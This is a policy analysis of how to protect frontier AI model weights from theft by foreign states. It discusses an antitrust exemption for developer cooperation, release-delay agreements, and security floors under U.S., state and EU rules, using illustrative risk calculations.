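| Notice to the Justice Department | None | Written notice beforehand, naming the risk and the limits |
| Explicit ban on boycotts, price-fixing and exchanging price or cost information | Yes | No |
| Who must prove good faith and an exclusive security purpose | The companies | The companies |

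Most milder forms of cooperation would fall under the sharing clause. Because "assistance" includes software and staff, a rich developer could lend engineers to a poor one. The clause also covers evaluating and testing, so audits would fall under it too. It does not clearly cover cash, although "other resources" might include it. Even if it does, A and B would have no protection if they swapped cost figures to settle on a payment.

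The summary from Schiff's office says that boycotts would stay illegal, but the bill applies that ban only to the sharing clause. Cloud companies could give written notice and then claim that refusing to host a poorly protected developer was a way of "limiting" the use of its AI. A court might reject that reading, since the sponsors evidently did not intend it, but the wording could support it. The summary also wrongly says that companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action, when the bill requires notice only for agreements to delay or limit AI.

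The exemption would still leave companies with some legal uncertainty, because they would have to prove that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served another purpose. Distillation takes customers from developers as well as threatening national security, so a plaintiff could argue that companies cooperating against it were also protecting their revenue. Companies that received shared information would also need internal controls to stop their product teams from using it.

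The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that violated antitrust law if it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. That test fits the weakest-link problem well. Suppose two of three developers shared excellent defences and left out the third, so that a state attacked the third instead and had a better chance of success there than before. The department could argue that their cooperation had made theft more likely. This would be hard to prove, because there is little evidence on whether state hackers switch targets when one becomes harder to attack.

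An earlier draft gave the agencies more power. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Republican Bob Latta proposed in June, required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC. Companies would have lost the exemption if either agency found that they were acting in bad faith. The July bill leaves out the FTC and has the Justice Department go to court, which gives companies more certainty but leaves one fewer regulator to catch abuse.

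### Its fate in the defence bill

The CATS Act's best chance of becoming law in 2026 was the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier that year. NDTV Profit published a similar report, based on one unnamed source.

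That did not guarantee a place in the final version. The Senate had failed in July to open debate on its bill, by 50 votes to 46, so congressional leaders had to negotiate a compromise with the House. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reported that the final package could appear within days and that leaders had approved three measures on chip exports for it. It was not yet public whether the antitrust exemption had survived. If it had not, both CATS bills would lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, but they have sponsors in both parties and could be reintroduced.

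### Do developers need an exemption?

Supporters of legislation say that legal uncertainty alone discourages cooperation. Google says the bill introduced by Senators Banks and Schiff would provide clear rules for sharing threat intelligence, and Encode AI, a campaign group, adds that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). Schnabel and Crane also argue that a law would keep antitrust from deterring legitimate work (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a narrow waiver so that developers can coordinate on safety (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*).

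Even a small legal risk could keep a company quiet if it has little to gain by speaking. Suppose its lawyers see a 1% chance that sharing a warning leads to a $600 million judgment, an expected cost of $6 million. An antitrust exemption would remove that cost but give the company no reason to send the warning, which would mostly benefit rivals. The exemption would therefore do more for companies that already want to cooperate than for those with something to hide.

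Several companies already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum without an antitrust exemption. In mid-September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks, and that the three needed no antitrust waiver to do so. He compared the talks to airlines helping one another with safety. The companies have not published what they discussed, so the talks may have had little to do with protecting model weights. Lehane's view is compatible with Google's, because talks can be legal without an exemption while a binding standard or a refusal to deal remains legally risky.

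Antitrust officials were sceptical of the industry's requests. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that asking for both regulation and an exemption sounded like "moat digging", meaning that established companies would use safety rules to keep out challengers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing law has room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department was considering new guidance, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, thinks existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, says genuine security cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

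They are probably right about warnings and joint research, at least against prosecution by federal agencies. But private companies and state governments can also sue, and they don't have to follow the views of the FTC or the Justice Department. Gail Slater, who led the antitrust division in 2025 and now works at American Compass, a conservative think tank, supports the CATS Act and calls its exemption "well crafted".

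Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it would challenge a specific plan. A letter doesn't stop private lawsuits, though it could help persuade a court that the plan is lawful. If several developers submitted a detailed plan for a common standard with outside audits, the department's answer would show how much of the weakest-link programme current law allows, and so test the claim that no new legislation is needed.

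Ferguson's worry is strongest when large developers write the standard. Security has fixed costs, so a rule that costs every company $300 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a developer earning $30 billion and 30% from one earning $1 billion. The small developer might be the weakest link, but its larger competitors would profit from its exit either way. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would grant antitrust protection in exchange for open-weight releases, which would give smaller companies something in return. But publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities would give every state what the cooperation was meant to protect. The exchange makes more sense for older models whose abilities anyone can already get for free.

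### Agreements to slow down

An agreement to delay new models raises harder antitrust questions than an agreement to protect them. Five companies that share security warnings still compete to release the best product. If they all agree to wait six months, customers have to use older models, and none of the five fears losing business to the others, as in a price-fixing cartel. One developer can slow down on its own without any antitrust problem, but it risks falling behind, so it might want an agreement.

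Courts may also refuse to weigh safety against lost competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers that forbade its members to discuss prices with clients until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that Congress, not private groups, decides whether competition is good for the public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel whether developers should get special treatment for slowing or coordinating releases. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. One antitrust expert cited the 1978 case, and another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

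The panel was asked about slowing releases, so its answers are weaker evidence against an exemption for warnings and audits. The CATS Act covers both kinds of cooperation in one bill, so a modest security measure depends on a much more contested one. Congress could pass the sharing clause alone and debate slowing releases separately.

Some security rules are also agreements to slow down. Suppose developers agree not to run any model that can automate AI research until its weights have SL4 protection, and the protection takes two years longer to build than the model. They would then have to hold the model back for two years. A court applying the rule of reason could ask whether security requires the delay, and whether a company that finishes its protection early may release its model early. A fixed release date for everyone would fail that test because it would also hold back developers that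 were already secure.

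## Should every frontier developer meet the same security floor?

Developers that agree on a minimum level of security and punish companies below it risk an antitrust case. A government can require the same minimum by law. It would have to choose between one floor for every covered developer and a tiered system that demands more of some.

### One floor or several

When several developers hold comparable models, a uniform security floor puts pressure where it does the most good, because it requires changes only from companies below it. It also means no company has to fear being the only one to spend on security. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (how well it does what its makers intend). When the leaders are so close, a company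 that delays alone can lose its place, but if every leading developer has to delay, their order should stay roughly the same.

Tiered security requirements cost less than holding every developer to the same high standard. In an invented example, three companies hold frontier models, and three others hold models no better than ones anyone can download. Basic protection costs a company $60 million a year and leaves a state attacker with a 40% chance of success. Strong protection costs $300 million a year and leaves a 10% chance. The state attacks all three frontier developers, and the outcome of each attack is independent of the others. One frontier developer and all three of the other companies have little revenue.

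| Rule | Cost per year | Chance that the state steals a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic protection for all six | $360 million | 78% |
| Strong protection for all six | $1.8 billion | 27% |
| Strong protection for frontier models, basic for the rest | $1.08 billion | 27% |
| Strong protection for companies with high revenue, basic for the rest | $840 million | 51% |

Strong protection for the three older models has no benefit, since the state can download their equivalents. Exempting the small frontier developer from it saves $240 million a year but raises the chance of a theft by 24 percentage points. If a stolen model did $10 billion of harm, that added risk would cost outsiders $2.4 billion on average.

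A common floor is compatible with tiers if the tier depends on the model instead of the company. A biology laboratory that handles Ebola virus needs the highest of four biosafety levels, whether it belongs to a university or a drug company. The Pentagon's certification scheme also based its levels on the information a supplier held. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper that names no author or organisation, proposes the same approach for AI. American science, health, defence and intelligence agencies would define hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, set the safeguards for each, and publish the levels within six months.

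The same security floor would apply to everyone who held a model of a given ability, and it would rise with ability. It would also have to cover any cloud company that hosted the weights, because attackers could steal them from there too.

### Which developers a rule would catch

Most of the rules American legislators have written are based on company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. So does the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft adds a lower tier for developers with more than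 $50 million in revenue, which must report thefts of model weights, but only developers above $500 million must publish how they protect their weights.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small firms. But revenue reflects a company's sales, which matter little to a thief. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model as good as any rival's and sell nothing. The House draft also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose first product took off in March would not count as large until the following January. By then, free models might have caught up with that product.

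A second bill shows how a revenue test can exempt important systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed down or stopped. The act covers only systems that are offered to others, cost over $100 million in computing to train, and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before. Read literally, the revenue test exempts every new system in its first year. The bill is meant for shutting systems down, but a security rule with the same tests would leave out unreleased models, which are the ones most worth stealing.

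Representative Pramila Jayapal would use a company's value instead. Her proposal, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones to get a charter from a new agency. This threshold would cover a start-up with investors and no customers, but it would also put a billion-dollar company with a weak model in the stricter tier.

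Training computation is a more relevant measure, and a company knows the figure before it starts. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill that relies on it alone, with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. But developers keep learning to produce the same abilities with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in one year would take 10²⁶ the next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after, well below the Senate bill's threshold. Under that bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it.

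Thieves care about a model's measured ability, and President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 uses that to decide which models it covers. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), a classified test of hacking skill determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) controls the designation. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finished the framework by early August but has kept it confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check where the threshold is. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that officials would vet only the top American products and exempt cheaper ones. Price is a poor guide to danger, since some cheap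 models found nearly every planted flaw in a hacking test in 2026.

| Trigger | When a company knows it is covered | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | After the year's accounts | Strong models that earn little, and new products |
| Company value | After it raises money | Nothing large, but it catches weak models too |
| Training computation | Before training | Efficient or distilled models |
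| Measured ability | During or after training | Abilities that nobody tests for |

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests combining the last two. The government would publish a simple screen based on computation or ability, so that developers knew whether to expect a review, and keep the detailed tests classified. Export rules have long worked this way, with published limits on encryption strength and secret assessment methods.

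A security floor could use the same design. Any developer planning a training run above 10²⁵ calculations would notify the government, whatever its revenue, and tests during training would determine the security level it had to meet. A small company with an ordinary model would then pay only for testing. The weakness is that tests could show the need for stronger security too late to build it. OpenAI already had Astra when it concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in the model, and nobody can build SL4 protection in a few weeks. A developer would therefore have to prepare for the ability it expected a run to produce, and a regulator would have to judge that forecast.

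### What the rules ask for

Hardly any of these rules set a level of protection. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The House draft has almost the same wording. Both let the company decide how much security is enough.

Requiring companies to keep their own security promises gives them a reason to promise less. The House draft sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, counting each day separately, so a developer that broke its own framework for a year could owe up to $365 million. A company that promised SL4 but reached SL3 would be breaking the law, while one that promised and reached only SL2 would comply, even though its weights would be easier to steal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose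 that AI rules should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies, and this requirement does poorly by that standard.

The rules also differ on what a company must report. Under SB 53, a theft of weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury, so a company would not have to report a foreign agency that copied a model and used it quietly. The House draft would make any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights reportable.

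The draft would also have private auditors, licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department, judge whether a developer's framework is adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or loss of control. An auditor could reasonably conclude that this definition excludes a theft that only lets a rival state catch up. The draft also calls for a report on the security of model weights, which suggests that its sponsors did not think they knew enough to set a required level of security.

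The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. A company that signs must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. It must also adopt measures such as encrypting stored weights and restricting who can reach them, or show that its alternatives work as well. This sets a floor at roughly RAND's SL3, but the floor covers state attackers only if the company names them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, though the EU's AI Act separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models.

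| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Weight protection required | Deadline for reporting a theft | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Whatever the company publishes | 15 days, if someone dies or is hurt | The state can sue |
| RAISE Act, New York | From January 2027 | Whatever the company publishes | 72 hours for the incidents it covers | A state office |
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Must stop at least insiders and non-state attackers | Five days | The EU's AI Office |
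| Great American AI Act | Draft, since replaced by a new bill | Whatever the company publishes | 15 days | Licensed private auditors |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Proposal | Set by government, rising with hazard | Set only for defence contractors, with no number of days | Federal examiners inside the company |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None in the published milestones | None in the published milestones | An outside auditor and a board committee |

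President Trump reached the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in September. CNA (2026), a Singaporean news outlet, reported that the signatories met officials on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for preventing models from getting into systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each board aims to meet by then to review compliance. These commitments concern what a model might do to other people's systems, so an auditor could check every item without learning whether a state could copy the weights.

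The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that grew out of the June draft, raises a separate question about who may set a security level. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI models for three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). During that time, neither the federal government nor state measures such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 could have set a minimum for weight security. In November Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Under that version, California could add a real minimum to SB 53. How California implements SB 53 will also matter elsewhere, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*.

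Most proposals also act too late. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan calls for audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November, would give the NSA access to a model before release. But the weights exist for months before release, and a state that steals them early gains the most. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* offers a better starting point by suggesting that Congress could make companies fix the problem before they train anything more powerful. Wiblin also thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American weights. No public evidence confirms this, and the proposal doesn't depend on it.

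### Objections to a floor

A floor set too low could make theft more likely. Suppose two developers each face a 10% risk of theft and a third faces 70%, so the chance of at least one theft is 76%. A floor that allowed a risk of 40% would cut the third developer's risk to that level and the overall chance to 51%. But if the two stronger developers relaxed to the legal minimum, the overall chance would be 78%, slightly higher than with no rule. How likely they are to relax depends on why their security was stronger. A developer that protects its weights to safeguard its own business would probably keep its extra protections, but one that does so to satisfy regulators or customers might drop them. Regulators can reduce the danger by refusing to treat compliance as a defence against liability, and by raising the floor whenever tests show that attackers have improved.

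The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* favours relying on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance is usually voluntary and is updated with companies' help. Flexible guidance would go out of date more slowly than a statute. Defence suppliers show the risk of leaving it optional, though, since many claimed to meet NIST requirements and did not. Congress could combine the two by requiring an outcome, such as that a skilled team cannot extract the weights within a month, and leaving the methods to guidance.

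Fixed costs are a more serious worry, because they fall hardest on small developers and so favour large ones. Tying a developer's required security level to its models' ability removes the burden from most small firms, but not from a small firm that reaches the frontier. Such a firm could rent space in a secure data centre shared by several developers, which might also benefit the public by making theft less likely. If three separate sites each have a 10% risk of a break-in, a state has a 27% chance of stealing at least one model, compared with 10% for one shared site with the same defences. However, a single break-in at the shared site would expose all three models, and a state might put its best people on such a valuable target. The risk would stay at 10% only if the site could withstand that extra effort.

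A national floor does not cover foreign developers. Suppose four American developers each cut their risk of theft from 40% to 10% while a foreign one with a comparable model stays at 60%. The chance of at least one theft falls from 95% to 74%, and it would fall to 41% if the foreign company also reached 10%. So a national rule is worth having, but about three-fifths of the possible gain depends on the foreign company. The EU partly avoids this problem by regulating any developer that sells in its market, wherever it is based. Cantwell wants common standards with allies, which would cover most of the remaining companies outside China.

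Open-weight models are a good reason to limit a security floor, and the EU code exempts a model whose abilities are inferior to those of at least one that anyone can download. Such an exemption needs careful wording. On Epoch's September scores, for example, Google's best released model fell short of the open-weight Kimi K3 by only 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. A model that is slightly worse on average may also be much better at hacking. A safer exemption would require open-weight models to match a developer's model on each dangerous ability. If a company used a model in-house for six months and open-weight models caught up four months after release, the floor would apply to that model for ten months. A leading company that replaced its best model twice a year would therefore always have at least one model covered by the floor, while a company that had fallen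 well behind would have none.

Companies have begun to let outsiders check on them, but with limited access. OpenAI announced in November that staff from four research organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. Someone looking for weak security needs both kinds of access, because staff know which rules their colleagues ignore.

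Government inspectors would have the legal power to insist. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews, according to MeriTalk. But his bill also allows for the government's limits, letting a developer release its model if the review misses its deadline. The June House draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre in the Commerce Department. If a proper break-in test took 20 specialists at $500,000 each, testing ten developers once a year would use the whole budget, and the centre has dozens of other duties. The draft lets the centre charge large developers fees, which would fund the testing more reliably than yearly votes in Congress.

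Checking that developers meet the floor can also add a weak link. The 2025 Senate bill would require developers to hand over their weights on request. If three developers each faced an independent 10% risk of theft, and an agency held copies with a 5% risk, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 27% to 31%. Inspectors should therefore work at the developer's site and leave the weights there.

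Leicht's *Locked Down* raises a different concern, that security measures could put frontier AI "in the hands of the intelligence community or capricious political appointees". Secret criteria make that more likely, because a company can't appeal against a standard it has never seen. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* partly addresses this by limiting its federal examiners to national security and keeping them out of content moderation and business decisions. Publishing the required levels, while keeping each company's test results confidential, would limit officials' discretion without showing attackers which companies are least secure.

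### Paying for security instead

A government could subsidize the weakest developer's security instead of mandating a floor. In the six-company example, it would have to pay the small frontier developer $240 million a year, the difference in cost between basic and strong protection. The chance of a theft would fall from 51% to 27%, as it would under a compulsory floor. The country would spend the same amount either way, but the government would pay the $240 million instead of the developer.

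However, if the payments gave the least protected developer $240 million a year, the two larger developers would have a reason to let their own security slip. If both did, the yearly bill would triple to $720 million, and all three would be exposed until the money arrived. The laboratory games are also discouraging, since players who made the greatest effort while it was free stopped when they had to pay again. A subsidy works better on top of a floor. Every holder of a frontier model would have to meet the required level, and the government would cover part of the cost for companies below a certain income. The revenue line would be better used to decide who gets help than who is exempt.

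Help from intelligence agencies is much cheaper, and companies can't buy it. An employer can check a candidate's references but not whether a foreign agency has contacted him. American codebreakers exposed Klaus Fuchs after his employers had trusted him for years. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a proposal from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly that would have the NSA look for weaknesses in advanced AI systems and issue guidance against theft, sabotage and espionage. Once the agency has found a method of attack, it can warn another company at almost no extra cost.

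Suppose 50 counter-intelligence officers cost $400,000 each, or $20 million a year, and their work cut the risk of theft at each of three developers with basic protection from 40% to 36%. The chance of a theft from at least one of them would fall from 78% to 74%. If a theft caused $10 billion of harm, that reduction would be worth about $460 million. This is a far better return per dollar than strong protection would give, but strong protection would cut the chance to 27%. The officers also cannot make a company act on their advice, and guidance alone will change little at a company whose security is weak because repairs would interrupt research.

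The other advantage of help is that the president could start without Congress. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. A mandate would have to pass Congress. Both parties have backed bills for compulsory, risk-based frameworks, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, so they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.
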